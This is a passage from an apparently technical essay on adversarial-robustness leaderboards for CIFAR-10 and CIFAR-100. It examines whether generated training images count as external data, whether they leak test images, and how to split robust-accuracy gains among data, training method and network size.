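3. Draw new points from the Gaussian distribution with that mean and covariance, and turn them back into images.
4. Repeat for the other nine classes, and let the ordinary classifier label the results until there are 100,000 images per class.

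The resulting million images are extremely blurry, with an FID of 117.62, compared with 3.15 for DDPM. Gowal and colleagues trained a WRN-28-10 on batches with different shares of real images. Every share between 50% and 90% improved robust accuracy over training on the original images alone, and 80% was the best, with a gain of 0.93 points. Below 50%, adding the blurry images lowered robust accuracy.

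The gain of 0.93 points is small but probably real. Ten networks trained without the extra images had a standard deviation of 0.39 points, and the gain appeared across a wide range of shares of generated images. It is about as large as the gain from well-known changes to the training method, such as TRADES or averaging a network's weights during training.

Gowal and colleagues explain the result with a theorem about networks of unlimited capacity. For such a network, the generated images need not be realistic overall. However, the labeling classifier must be right on all realistic images, the generator must not produce images that act as attacks on that classifier, and the generator must have some chance of producing something close to any realistic image. The blurry images don't strictly meet the last condition, because apart from the final clipping of color values, they have only 200 dimensions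 of variation per class and cannot reproduce fine detail. The theorem therefore makes the result less surprising but doesn't fully explain it.

### Comparison with flips, crops and CutMix

Nobody would say that the Gaussian generator has access to new photographs, since all it stores is some averages and correlations of the old ones. That makes it a good test of whether generated images differ from ordinary augmentation. The table lists the gain in robust accuracy over standard padding and cropping for a WRN-28-10 on CIFAR-10, along with the share of new images whose nearest neighbor in Inception features is a training image. The gains come from Rebuffi and colleagues and Gowal and colleagues, and the shares from the latter:

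| Source of the images | Gain (points) | Nearest neighbor is a training image |
|---|---|---|
| MixUp (blends two images) | 0.91 | 90.34% |
| Class-wise Gaussians | 0.93 | 0.13% |
| CutMix | 3.06 | 60.30% |
| DDPM | 6.29 | 29.29% |

MixUp and the Gaussian images produce practically the same gain, and both are simple calculations on the training set. It would be odd to count one as method and the other as extra data.

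Augmentation can't be separated from generation by the number of distinct images, by whether the method learns from data, or by whether the images are stored in advance. With the usual padding of four pixels on each side, a crop can land in 81 positions, and flipping doubles that to 162 versions of each photograph, so networks trained only on the original set already train on up to 8.1 million different images. AutoAugment, which everyone treats as augmentation, also learns its transformations from data. Gowal and colleagues saved their generated images in advance only for efficiency and could have produced them during training.

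A better candidate is how far the new images move from the old ones. Flips, crops and CutMix stay close to the one or two photographs they start from, whereas a generator combines what it learned from thousands. Rebuffi and colleagues measured this with LPIPS, a distance based on the features of another pretrained network, and included the real images from 80 Million Tiny Images:

| Source of the images | Neighbor in training set | Neighbor in test set | Neighbor in the same new set |
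|---|---|---|---|
| CutMix | 84.04% | 4.45% | 11.51% |
| DDPM | 21.79% | 20.16% | 58.05% |
| 80 Million Tiny Images | 30.12% | 29.20% | 40.68% |

By this measure, DDPM images resemble external data much more than they resemble augmented images. They also behave like external data when combined with CutMix. On a WRN-28-10, CutMix alone raised robust accuracy by 3.06 points. It added nothing with a million DDPM images and lowered accuracy by about a point with the 500,000 real images. On the larger WRN-70-16, it added 0.62 points with the generated images and 0.68 with the real ones.

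The two conventions thus follow different criteria. Generated images belong with augmentation if the criterion is origin, because both are computed from the original set. If the criterion is effect on training, images from good generators belong with external data, and those from the Gaussian generator fall somewhere between augmentation and external data.

### What a data rule is meant to protect

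The right criterion for the mark depends on the purpose of the rule. One purpose is equal access. If external data needed no mark, a company could top the leaderboard by using a large private photo collection, and nobody else could repeat the result. Generated images are mostly accessible, since anyone can train a generator on CIFAR-10, and Gowal and colleagues published theirs. But 300 million CIFAR-10-sized images take up about 920 gigabytes uncompressed, compared with about 150 megabytes for the original training set, so using them takes more storage and computing power than many academic groups have.

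A data rule can also be used to measure how much robustness 50,000 labeled photographs can provide. This matters in areas such as medical imaging, where more images may be impossible to get. For that purpose, generated images should not count as extra data, and the leading entry's 73.71% is a valid answer regardless of how much computation it required.

A leaderboard of training methods is best suited to comparing them on equal terms. Croce and colleagues introduced the mark because extra data gives a clear advantage, and generated images give much of the same advantage. When Rebuffi and colleagues trained a WRN-28-10, 500,000 real images raised robust accuracy by 8.61 points and a million DDPM images raised it by 6.29, nearly three quarters as much. Either gain would obscure a one-point improvement from a new loss function on a network trained on the original set.

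Generated images change how much a group gains from longer training, which matters even if the rule restricts only inputs and anyone is free to generate images. When Wang and colleagues trained a WRN-28-10 for 400 epochs without them, robust accuracy peaked at 54.37% around epoch 91 and fell to 45.29% by the end. With 20 million generated images, it rose from 63.69% with 400 epochs of training to 67.31% with 2,400. Each epoch took the same amount of computation with or without generated images, because it always contained 50,000 images in total. A group with more computing power can therefore use it to raise robust accuracy if it trains on generated images, but gains little from longer training on the original set alone.

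The number of images is a poor measure of this advantage. In experiments by Wang and colleagues, going from 1 million to 50 million generated images added only 1.18 points when training was fixed at 400 epochs. Their longest runs used 40,000 generated images per epoch, so a single pass through 300 million would take 7,500 epochs. Much of the value of a set that large therefore depends on how long the network trains, and it does not provide 6,000 times as much useful data as CIFAR-10.

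It is defensible to say that a model trained on generated images used no external data, as long as the generator, the labeling classifier and any network that selects individual images were all trained only on the original set. But that doesn't make its score comparable with that of a network trained on 50,000 photographs alone.

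## Whether generated training images resemble the test images too closely

A robust accuracy score measures generalization only if the test images are new to the network. Pan and colleagues doubt that this still holds for networks trained on very large generated sets. They compared images by feature-level similarity, meaning closeness in the internal activations of a neural network rather than pixel by pixel, and reported three results:

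1. Generated sets are significantly more similar to the test set than the original training set is.
2. The test images that benefit most from generated images are the ones with the highest similarity scores.
3. Training on a small fraction of the generated images, for example the 1% most similar to the test set, can give robustness comparable to training on all of them.

Pan and colleagues conclude that models trained on many generated images "effectively train on near-duplicates of test instances". They call this an "Implicit Information Advantage" and think that current benchmarks may overestimate robustness because of it. They attribute the similarity to random sampling, since a generator that produces enough images will produce some that resemble the test images. They don't accuse anyone of giving test images to a generator.

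The same is true of collecting more photographs. Additional images help a classifier largely because some of them land near the images it will meet later. The similarity is a problem only if the generated images contain information about the particular 10,000 photographs in the test set, beyond what the training set already reveals. Write $T$ for the test set, with $S$ for the training set and $G$ for the generated images as before. If the generator and the labeling classifier learned only from $S$, the earlier argument about mutual information applies to $T$ as well:

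$$I(T;G \mid S) = 0.$$

Leakage means that this quantity is above zero. Closeness to the test images doesn't establish that.

### How close a larger set should be

Suppose somebody added a million new photographs to CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images, taken from the same source and with no connection to the test set. For any test image, each of the 1,050,000 training images would be equally likely to be the nearest, so the nearest would be a new photograph 95.2% of the time. With 300 million new photographs, the figure would be 99.98%. A generated set 20 or 6,000 times as large as the original should therefore contain a closer match than the original does for almost every test image, even if no test data leaked into it.

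However, the matches get closer only slowly as images are added. If images vary along $k$ independent directions, the typical distance from a test image to its nearest neighbor among $N$ images shrinks in proportion to $N^{-1/k}$. If $k = 25$, for example, a million additional images bring the nearest neighbor about 11% closer, and 300 million bring it about 29% closer. Halving the distance would take roughly 34 million times as many images. So ordinary sampling easily explains greater similarity, but it doesn't readily explain what most people would call near-duplicates.

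A generator can also raise average similarity by producing bland images. In a high-dimensional Gaussian distribution, two random points are about $\sqrt{2}$ times as far from each other as either is from the center. An image near the average is therefore closer to a typical test image than another real photograph would be, although it may not resemble any test image.

A fair comparison uses sets of equal size, as Gowal and colleagues did when they counted nearest neighbors. With Inception features, training and test images made up practically equal shares of the nearest neighbors. With LPIPS features, 31.20% of the nearest neighbors were training images and 26.39% were test images. If anything, then, the generated images resemble the generator's training images more than the test images.

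Gowal and colleagues also matched each generated image to its closest test image and counted how many different test images were matched. With 10,000 DDPM images and LPIPS features, 43.80% of the test set was matched. With 10,000 real training photographs, the figure was 52.27%, though it seems to come from Inception features, so the comparison is rough. Neither count suggests that DDPM images fit the test set better than the same number of real photographs.

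### Why gains are larger near generated images

The link between similarity and benefit could also arise because some test images are more typical than others. A photograph of a frog on a plain background has close neighbors in any large set of frog pictures, real or generated, and a network can learn to classify it robustly from any of them. A less typical photograph has fewer neighbors and gains less. If this explains the correlation, the specific generated images near each test image matter little.

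A second generated set could separate these explanations. Researchers would train a network on the first set only, then measure how similar each test image is to the images in each set. If similarity to the unused set predicts the gains just as well as similarity to the training set, the gains depend on the kind of test image. If only similarity to the training set predicts them, the network is relying on particular training images close to the test images. Ordinary learning from nearby examples could also produce that second result, so the experiment would need test photographs that no generator could have been trained on.

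Gowal and colleagues ran an experiment that shows closeness at work where leakage is out of the question. Besides the CIFAR-10 test set, they tested the WRN-28-10s trained on generated images alone on 10,000 further images from the same generator:

| Generator | Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 test images | On held-out generated images | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DDPM | 58.43% | about 64% | 5.74 |
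| BigGAN | 43.34% | about 95% | 51.61 |

The held-out images come from the same distribution as the training images, so they tend to be closer to the training images than real photographs are, and the networks classify them better. If the million DDPM images had included near-duplicates of most test photographs, the network should have classified those photographs about as well as fresh DDPM images, but it did nearly six points worse.

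This evidence is only indirect, because the two test sets may differ in difficulty. Gowal and colleagues thought BigGAN's images were easier to classify robustly, possibly because they vary so little, and DDPM's images could be somewhat easier too. But the BigGAN result does show that a million generated images can be very similar to one another while helping much less on the real test set.

### Selecting the most similar 1%

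Pan and colleagues describe the result for the 1% of generated images most similar to the test set $T$ as striking, but they used $T$ to select those images. The full generated set $G$ satisfies $I(T;G \mid S) = 0$. Selecting a subset by its similarity to $T$ breaks this condition, so the experiment creates the leakage it is supposed to detect.

The selection could convey a lot of information about the test set. The top 1% of a million images is 10,000 images, the same number as in the CIFAR-10 test set. Choosing 10,000 images out of a million can convey up to about 81,000 bits, while all the CIFAR-10 test labels contain about 33,000 bits. Selecting by feature similarity concentrates training on the regions where the test images lie, but it doesn't give the network the test labels because it doesn't use them.

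A small subset can also do nearly as well as the full set without using test information. With training length fixed, Wang and colleagues came within about a point of their 50-million-image result using 2% as many generated images, which they did not pick by comparing them with the test set. The relevant baseline for the most similar 1% is therefore a random 1%.

Some generated images are also more useful than others for reasons unrelated to particular test photographs. Sehwag and colleagues scored 6 million DDPM images with a discriminator, a network that distinguishes real images from generated ones, and sorted them by score into ten equal groups. They trained a ResNet-18 on each group together with the CIFAR-10 training images. Robust accuracy was up to 4 points higher with the most realistic group than with the least realistic. Realistic images will often be close to test images too,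 so choosing images by their similarity to the test set probably selects many that would help on any test set.

Two variations would be more informative. One is to remove the most similar 1% and train on the other 99%. If robust accuracy barely changes, the gain didn't depend on those images. The other is to choose the 1% by similarity to one half of the test set and measure robust accuracy on both halves. If accuracy is higher on the half used for selection, the difference would show how much of the gain comes from targeting those photographs. Accuracy on the other half would show how much carries over to new ones.

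### How test photographs could get into a generated set

A generator is very unlikely to produce a recognizable copy of a test photograph unless its training images included that photograph or a near-copy of it. CIFAR-10's training set contains near-copies of some test images. Barz and Denzler (2019), in *Do we train on test data?*, used a small network's features to find the closest training image for each test image, and one person then inspected the pairs in order of distance. They found 286 test images with a duplicate in the training set and another 39 with a duplicate inside the test set. Most duplicates came from the same camera shot with a different crop, color or scale, others were only very similar, and none were exact copies. Whitton (2025), in a poster from Los Alamos National Laboratory, used a network trained to recognize matching pairs and found nearly 200 more.

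These duplicates make the test easier. An ordinary ResNet-110 misclassified 5.3% of the whole test set but none of the test images that had a duplicate in the training set. When Barz and Denzler replaced all the duplicates they knew of with new photographs, the average error of six architectures on CIFAR-10 rose by 0.41 percentage points, and only two of the six swapped places in the ranking.

Networks trained only on the original set have the same duplicates in their training data, so every entry shares this advantage. Generated images could increase it only by making the network more robust on those photographs. Even a generous estimate of that effect is small on CIFAR-10. Suppose a WRN-28-10 trained on the original images classifies 54.44% of the 286 test images correctly under attack, the same rate as on the rest, and generated images raise this to 100%. Its overall score would rise by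 1.3 points, or by 2.2 using Whitton's count of 482 duplicates. The actual gain from a million DDPM images was 6.29 points, so most of it must come from test images without a known duplicate.

The same calculation is much less reassuring for CIFAR-100, where Barz and Denzler found 891 test images with a duplicate in the training set. Gowal and colleagues used generated images to raise a WRN-28-10's robust accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 28.75% to 31.23%. Perfect robustness on the 891 images could add as much as 6.3 points, more than the entire gain of 2.48 points. That assumption is extreme, so this doesn't make leakage likely, but the duplicate count isn't low enough to rule it out.

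#### What diffusion models copy

In theory, a diffusion model that solved its training task perfectly would produce only copies of its training images. The task is to remove noise from those images, and *On Memorization in Diffusion Models* (Gu, Du and colleagues, 2023) points out that it has an exact solution. The ideal network moves each noisy image toward a weighted average of the training images, with most of the weight on the closest ones. As the noise shrinks, nearly all the weight falls on a single training image, and the output is a copy of it.

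Real networks don't reach this solution when they have enough training images. Gu and colleagues counted a generated image as a copy if its distance to the nearest training image was less than a third of its distance to the second nearest. They trained EDM, the kind of generator that Wang and colleagues used, on all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images and found no copies among 10,000 outputs. They found almost none with 10,000 or 20,000 training images. When they trained it on only 1,000 images for ten times the usual length, over 90% of outputs were copies. *Local Coverage Governs Memorization in Diffusion Models* (2026) also found that copying declined as the training set grew. But a large training set doesn't always prevent copying. When Gu and colleagues attached random labels to the 50,000 images, more than 65% of outputs were copies.

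A larger search did find copies. *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models* (Carlini et al., 2023) trained 16 generators, each on a random half of the CIFAR-10 training set, and produced about a million images. These included copies of 1,280 different training photographs, or 2.5% of the training set. That is about one copied photograph for every 800 generated images, so a sample of 10,000 could easily miss most of them. Gu and colleagues' rule also misses copies of photographs that appear twice in the training set, because the nearest and second-nearest training images are then equally close to the generated one.

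*Exposing flaws of generative model evaluation metrics* (2023) also reports exact copies among images from 13 CIFAR-10 generators, with more copying by the more complex generators. The paper gives no total because some of the images flagged as copies were hardly closer to their supposed original than that original was to its own neighbors.

Generated images that copy training photographs repeat what the classifier already has, which makes a generated set less useful but not unfair. They matter here only if the copied photograph has a near-copy in the test set. If copying were unrelated to such overlaps, about 7 of the 1,280 photographs would have a near-copy there. The number could be higher, because generators memorize duplicated photographs more easily, but it is unlikely to matter much in a test set of 10,000.

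The same experiments also show why feature similarity identifies near-duplicates poorly. Carlini and colleagues first tried a very strict limit on pixel distance, and nearly all the matches were plain blue skies or green landscapes. Structural similarity and distances between features of CLIP, a network trained on images and captions, weren't reliable on CIFAR-10 either. One new image was 0.06 from its nearest training photograph but about as close to many others, while a real copy was 0.07 from its original and more than 0.2 from almost everything else. They therefore measured the distance to the nearest photograph relative to the distances to the 50 nearest. To show that a generated set contains near-duplicates of test images, one could apply this relative measure to the test set and compare the number of matches with the number for photographs collected later.

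#### Contaminated sources

External data can leak test images much more directly than generated data can, because 80 Million Tiny Images contains the CIFAR-10 test photographs. *Out-distribution aware Self-training in an Open World Setting* (2020) describes removing 24,000 duplicates of CIFAR-10 test images from it. Under a broader definition from earlier work, the collection has nearly 14 million duplicates of the 10,000 test images, about as many as Carmon and colleagues removed. Because the number depends so heavily on the definition, a claim that a training set includes "near-duplicates" means little without the threshold used to identify them.

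A generator could also contaminate a leaderboard entry if it was trained on test images. *Local Coverage Governs Memorization in Diffusion Models* describes pooling CIFAR-10's training and test images and dividing them at random into three parts of about 20,000. The training data for a generator trained on one part would include roughly a third of the official test set. This design is reasonable for studying memorization, but it makes the generator's outputs unsuitable for training a RobustBench entry.

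When a generator's training images are unknown, a membership test might help. It uses the generator's loss on an image to guess whether that image was in the training set. The version that Carlini and colleagues used on CIFAR-10 identified over 70% of training images while wrongly flagging 1% of others. Applied to the 10,000 test images, it should flag about 100 if the generator trained on none of them and about 7,000 if it trained on all of them. The test requires the generator's weights and a set of comparison models, which is a lot of work for one leaderboard entry but feasible for a generator that many entries use.

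### Scores on new photographs

The most direct check is to measure robust accuracy on photographs that were not used to build the models or the benchmark. CIFAR-10.1 contains about 2,000 such images, which other researchers later sampled from 80 Million Tiny Images. A network should keep most of its advantage on CIFAR-10.1 if the generated images improved its robustness generally, and lose it if they helped by resembling the 10,000 official test images.

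Croce and colleagues used AutoAttack to test their downloadable models on CIFAR-10.1 and two other variants of CIFAR-10, one with images from a different source and one with corrupted images. Models with higher robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 also had higher robust accuracy on all three variants. *OODRobustBench*, a benchmark for robustness on shifted data, reports a similar pattern across 706 robust models. Robust accuracy is much lower on the shifted data, but it rises linearly with robust accuracy on the original data.

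Both results are evidence against the idea that leaderboard progress is mostly an artifact of the CIFAR-10 test set, but they are weaker evidence about generated images in particular. A correlation across models that range from weak to strong could stay high even if every model trained on generated images fell two or three points below the line. The models that Croce and colleagues tested also predate the EDM-based entries that now lead the table. The relevant test is whether models trained with generated images fall further below their CIFAR-10 scores than models trained without them.

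One could answer this question by testing the WRN-28-10 of Gowal and colleagues, trained with and without DDPM images, on CIFAR-10.1. That set has 2,000 photographs, so a score near 60% has a standard error of about 1.1 points. The test could detect the loss of most of the 6.29-point gain but not the loss of half a point. This test suits generated images better than external data, because images from 80 Million Tiny Images may include the CIFAR-10.1 photographs.

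Removing suspicious test images takes less work, but the results are harder to interpret. *Big Transfer (BiT)* (2019), a study of networks pretrained on very large image collections, reports scores before and after deleting test images with near-duplicates in the pretraining data, and the scores barely changed. On CIFAR-10, deleting the test images closest to a generated set would also delete many easy ones, so scores would fall even without leakage. A fair comparison would therefore also test a network trained only on the original images on the reduced test set. Only a larger fall in the score of the network trained with generated images would suggest that it had benefited from near-duplicates.

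## How to split a leaderboard gain into data, method and model size

The robust accuracy of a leaderboard entry depends on at least four choices: the training method $m$, the data regime $d$, the network $s$ and the amount of training $c$, meaning the number of epochs and the batch size. One can write the score as

$$R(m, d, s, c) + \text{noise},$$

where the noise covers whatever changes between two runs of the same program, such as the random initial weights. To isolate the effect of one choice, a researcher has to train two networks that differ only in that choice.

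The data gain is then $R(m, d_1, s, c) - R(m, d_0, s, c)$, and the method gain is $R(m_1, d, s, c) - R(m_0, d, s, c)$. The size gain is calculated the same way, by comparing two networks. Each gain depends on the choices held fixed. For example, a new loss function may add two points on the original 50,000 images and nothing on a larger set.

### Four networks instead of two

The smallest experiment that can detect this dependence trains two methods in two data regimes. Let $R_{00}$ be the score with the old method and the original images, $R_{10}$ the score with only the method changed, $R_{01}$ with only the data changed, and $R_{11}$ with both changed. The interaction is the amount by which the method gain changes when the data regime changes:

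$$I = (R_{11} - R_{01}) - (R_{10} - R_{00}).$$

Rearranging the terms shows that $I$ is also the amount by which the data gain changes when the method changes. If $I = 0$, the total gain is the sum of the data gain and the method gain.

Gowal, Qin and colleagues (2020), in *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples*, ran this experiment with a WRN-28-10 and the 500,000 external images of Carmon and colleagues. They compared the adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues with TRADES and with MART, whose loss treats misclassified images differently from correctly classified ones:

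| Training method | Original images only | With external images | Data gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues | 50.80% | 58.41% | 7.61 |
| TRADES | 51.91% | 59.45% | 7.54 |
| MART | 51.93% | 58.25% | 6.32 |

TRADES gains 1.11 points over the older method without external images and 1.04 with them, an interaction of −0.07. MART gains 1.13 points without them but loses 0.16 with them, an interaction of −1.29. TRADES and MART therefore look equally good on the original images alone, but TRADES is 1.20 points better with external images.

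An interaction is noisier than a single gain. If one training run has a standard deviation of $\sigma$, the difference between two runs has one of $\sqrt{2}\,\sigma$, and an interaction computed from four runs has one of $2\sigma$. Gowal and colleagues repeated the first row of the table ten times and found a $\sigma$ of about 0.25 points, so an interaction based on single runs has a standard deviation of about half a point. The TRADES interaction is therefore indistinguishable from zero, while the MART interaction is probably real.

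All four networks also have to be tested against the same attack. In one extreme case, a WRN-70-16 trained with MART scored 71.08% under a 20-step PGD attack and 60.63% under a stronger combination of attacks, a difference larger than any data gain in the table.

### Why the order of the changes matters

Write $D$ for the data gain with the old method and $M$ for the method gain on the original images. The total gain is

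$$R_{11} - R_{00} = D + M + I.$$

If a researcher adds the images first, the measured data gain is $D$ and the method gain is $M + I$. If the researcher changes the method first, the method gain is $M$ and the data gain is $D + I$. The starting and final networks are the same in either order, but the interaction $I$ counts toward whichever factor changes second.

The cut-and-paste augmentation CutMix gives a large interaction. Rebuffi and colleagues trained two sizes of network with and without it, in two data regimes:

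| Network | Training images | Padding and cropping | CutMix | Gain from CutMix (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WRN-28-10 | Original only | 54.44% | 57.50% | 3.06 |
| WRN-28-10 | With external images | 63.05% | 62.06% | −0.99 |
| WRN-70-16 | Original only | 57.17% | 60.07% | 2.90 |
| WRN-70-16 | With external images | 65.88% | 66.56% | 0.68 |

On the smaller network, the total gain from CutMix and external images is 7.62 points. If the images are added first, they contribute 8.61 points and CutMix then subtracts 0.99. If CutMix is added first, it contributes 3.06 points and the images then contribute 4.56. A paper about CutMix and a paper about external data could therefore both correctly report very different splits of the same gain.

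The last score in the table, 66.56%, belongs to the entry at rank 11 on RobustBench. Because the table contains all eight combinations of two methods, two data regimes and two networks, it is possible to split this entry's 12.12-point lead over the simplest network in the table. Three changes can happen in six different orders. The split below gives the smallest and largest gain for each change, and the average over all six orders:

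| Change | Smallest gain | Largest gain | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| CutMix | −0.99 | 3.06 | 1.6 |
| External images | 4.56 | 8.71 | 7.2 |
| Larger network | 2.57 | 4.50 | 3.3 |

This average is called the Shapley value, and game theory uses it to divide a joint payoff among players. The three averages add up to the total gain, and none depends on an arbitrary choice of order. But computing them requires training $2^k$ networks for $k$ changes, and they don't measure what any particular group would gain. A group that already has external images and a WRN-28-10 would lose about a point by adopting CutMix, even though CutMix's average is positive.

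External images contribute the most in every order, so the ranking of the three changes is clearer than their exact shares. The share credited to the images also includes the effect of longer training, because Rebuffi and colleagues trained for 800 epochs with external images and 400 without them.

The size of an interaction also depends on the scale. With external images, the gain from TRADES is slightly smaller in percentage points but slightly larger as a share of the remaining robust errors (2.5%, up from 2.3% without them). The interaction for CutMix on the WRN-28-10 is negative on both scales because the gain from CutMix changes sign when external images are added.

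### Matched pairs on the CIFAR-10 leaderboard

Most leaderboard entries don't belong to a complete set of combinations, so a reader has to look for pairs that come close to differing in one factor. The pairs below use scores from RobustBench:

| Main change | Network | Robust accuracy | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| External images added | WRN-70-16 | 57.14% to 65.87% | 8.73 |
| 1 million to 100 million DDPM images | WRN-28-10 | 60.73% to 63.38% | 2.65 |
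| DDPM images (100 million) to EDM images (20 million) | WRN-28-10 | 63.38% to 67.31% | 3.93 |
| Larger network, 100 million DDPM images | WRN-28-10 to WRN-70-16 | 63.38% to 66.10% | 2.72 |
| New loss (Decoupled KL), 20 million EDM images | WRN-28-10 | 67.31% to 67.73% | 0.42 |
| New architecture, 50 million generated images | WRN-70-16 to RaWideResNet-70-16 | 70.69% to 71.07% | 0.38 |

#### External images

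The first pair of networks comes from the 2020 paper by Gowal and colleagues, who trained both with TRADES, the same activation function and weight averaging. But they used different learning rate schedules, because the best schedule with external images was not the best one without them.

The gain also depends on which external images are used. The 65.87% entry used a new set, extracted from 80 Million Tiny Images with a different classifier. With the set from Carmon and colleagues, the same network reached 65.06%, which reduces the data gain from 8.73 to 7.92 points. The two sets were drawn from the same collection by nearly the same procedure, but the resulting accuracies differ by 0.81 points, about twice the gain from the new loss in the table.

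#### Number of generated images

The 2.65-point gain from using 100 times as many DDPM images comes partly from longer training. According to Wang and colleagues, the network with 1 million images was trained for 800 epochs and the one with 100 million was trained for 2,000, at the same batch size. In their own experiments with 20 million EDM images, training for 2,000 epochs instead of 800 raised robust accuracy from 65.66% to 67.22%. If longer training helped as much with DDPM images, it would account for 1.56 of the 2.65 points.

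Their runs with a fixed length of 400 epochs give a cleaner measurement, because only the number of EDM images changed. The first 500,000 images raised a WRN-28-10 from 54.37% to 62.76%, and the next 49.5 million added only 1.77 points. With 50,000 images per epoch, 70% of them generated, a run draws 14 million generated images in total, too few to use all of the 20-million or 50-million set. The 0.26-point difference between those two sets is therefore probably mostly noise.

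#### The generator

The newer generator gives a larger gain with a fifth as many images, so the number of images can't explain it. Training settings explain little of it either. The EDM entry trained for 2,400 epochs instead of 2,000 and used batches of 2,048 instead of 1,024. In separate tests by Wang and colleagues, changes of this size added 0.09 and 0.21 points. Subtracting both leaves about 3.6 of the 3.93 points.

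In the closest match, two networks with 1 million generated images each, replacing DDPM with EDM adds 3.23 points. But the images were also labeled differently. An ordinary classifier labeled the DDPM images, while EDM generated each image for a requested class, which became its label. When Wang and colleagues tried both labeling methods with EDM, requesting the class gave 63.35% and labeling afterwards gave 62.45%. So roughly 0.9 of the 3.23 points probably come from the class labels and 2.3 from other differences, mainly the better generator.

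#### Network size

The size comparison is well matched, since both networks trained on 100 million DDPM images for 2,000 epochs with the same batch size. The gain of 2.72 points is also close to the gains from size measured with other training data. Without CutMix, Rebuffi and colleagues measured gains of 2.73 points on the original images and 2.83 with external ones. For these two networks, size and data seem to contribute almost independently.

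Equal epochs don't mean equal computation, however. In the 2020 experiments of Gowal and colleagues, the larger network took about 4 hours to reach its peak on the original images, and the smaller one took an hour and a quarter. The size gain therefore reflects roughly three times the training time as well as a larger network.

Robustness also depends on the network's shape. A WRN-46-15 and a WRN-28-20 take about the same time to train, but the deeper, narrower WRN-46-15 was more robust by 0.96 points on the original images and 0.66 points with external ones. Both differences exceed the gain from the new architecture in the table.

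That architecture comes from *Robust Principles* (2023), which modified the WideResNet design while keeping the nominal depth and width. RobustBench lists no epochs, batch sizes or repeated runs for either network, so the 0.38-point difference could come from the design, the training settings or chance.

### The Decoupled KL loss in two data regimes

The new loss in the table comes from *Decoupled Kullback-Leibler Divergence Loss* (Cui, Tian and colleagues, 2023). The penalty in TRADES is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence $\sum_j p_j \log(p_j/q_j)$, where $p_j$ and $q_j$ are the predicted probabilities of class $j$ for the clean and perturbed images.

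Cui and colleagues proved that this penalty has the same gradients as the sum of two simpler terms. One is a weighted squared error, which compares the gaps between class scores on the two images. The other is a cross-entropy. They then made two changes to the squared error:

1. Its gradient now passes through the outputs for both images, where before it passed only through those for the clean image.
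2. Its weights come from the average prediction for the whole class, so one badly misclassified image can't distort them.

They tested these changes one at a time on CIFAR-100 without generated images. Robust accuracy was 30.29% with the original KL loss and 30.20% with the rewritten version. Since the two have identical gradients, the 0.09-point difference gives an idea of the noise. The first change raised the score to 30.42%. The second, averaging over the class, raised it to 31.91% and so accounts for nearly all of the gain.

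Their paper also has results with generated images, which makes a two-by-two table possible for each dataset:

| Dataset | Generated images | Network | Baseline | New loss | Method gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | None | WRN-34-10 | 56.17% | 57.09% | 0.92 |
| CIFAR-10 | 20 million | WRN-28-10 | 67.31% | 67.75% | 0.44 |
| CIFAR-100 | None | WRN-34-10 | 30.29% | 31.91% | 1.62 |
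| CIFAR-100 | 50 million | WRN-28-10 | 38.83% | 39.18% | 0.35 |

On CIFAR-10, the data gain is 11.14 points with the baseline and 10.66 with the new loss, so the interaction is −0.48 points. On CIFAR-100, the data gains are 8.54 and 7.27 points, so the interaction is −1.27. On both datasets, the data gain is many times the method gain, and the new loss helps less when generated images are present.

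The rows with generated images are the best-matched comparisons of training methods in this group. Cui and colleagues reused the code and settings of Wang and colleagues and replaced only the loss. They averaged their results over three runs, so the paper gives 67.75%, while RobustBench gives 67.73% for a single network. The baselines of 67.31% and 38.83% are identical to the figures Wang and colleagues published, so they are probably not new averages.

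The CIFAR-10 row without generated images is a weaker comparison. Its baseline is the published score of adversarial weight perturbation (AWP), a method that also perturbs the network's weights during training. Cui and colleagues combined their loss with AWP and with a perturbation limit that grows during training, so the growing limit may account for some of the 0.92-point gain. On CIFAR-100, AWP alone has a published score of 28.86%, while their own baseline with the old loss reached 30.29%. The new loss gained 1.62 points over their own baseline, but it would appear to gain 3.05 points if measured against AWP's published score.

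The network also changes between the two data regimes, from a WRN-34-10 to a WRN-28-10. This doesn't affect the method gain within a row, but the smaller gain with generated images could partly reflect the different network. The data gains are even harder to isolate, because the training length and batch size change as well. The network change probably makes the data gains look slightly too small, because a WRN-34-10 was 0.69 points more robust than a WRN-28-10 in Rebuffi and colleagues' experiments on the original CIFAR-10 images.

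Training a WRN-28-10 on the original images with each loss would fix most of these problems. Such runs require little compute by the standards of this field, since the experiments without generated images took 200 epochs on four consumer graphics cards.

The evidence that the gain shrinks with generated images is good for CIFAR-100 but only suggestive for CIFAR-10. If single runs varied by 0.25 points and every score were an average of three runs, the interaction would have a standard deviation of about 0.29 points. The measured interaction is more than four times that on CIFAR-100 but less than twice that on CIFAR-10.

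### A larger gain from the training recipe

Changes in training can still add several points when models are trained with additional images. Carmon and colleagues' WRN-28-10, trained with 500,000 external images, has a robust accuracy of 59.53%. The WRN-28-10 that Gowal and colleagues trained with external images in 2020 has 62.76%, a gain of 3.23 points at the same model size.

The two networks most likely used different images. The results table in the 2020 paper separately lists a WRN-70-16 trained on "data from Carmon et al.", but the WRN-28-10 has no such label, so it probably used the freshly extracted set. With Mądry and colleagues' basic adversarial training, switching a WRN-28-10 from the old set to a fresh one of the same size raised robust accuracy by 0.71 points. On the WRN-70-16 with the full recipe, the difference was 0.81. Subtracting either figure leaves roughly 2.5 points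 for the recipe.

Both groups used TRADES, so the loss can't explain the remaining gain. Gowal and colleagues tested the other main changes individually on a WRN-28-10 with Carmon and colleagues' images:

- Replacing ReLU, the usual activation function, with the smoother SiLU added 1.13 points.
- Raising the share of external images in each batch from 50% to 70% added 0.95 points.
- Averaging the network's weights over the course of training added 0.73 points.

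These add up to 2.81 points, slightly more than the estimated 2.5, so the changes overlap little. Only weight averaging is clearly a training method. SiLU is part of the network, though it doesn't make the network larger, and the share of external images could count as data or method. A report can reasonably attribute all 2.5 points to "method" only if it defines the word broadly.

The full recipe gave a similar gain without external images. At WRN-34-20 size, Gowal and colleagues raised the best AutoAttack result by 3.12 points, from 53.74% to 56.86%. The two gains start from different older recipes, so they don't form a proper two-by-two table, but they show no sign of the strong negative interaction found for CutMix.

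### What the pairs leave uncontrolled

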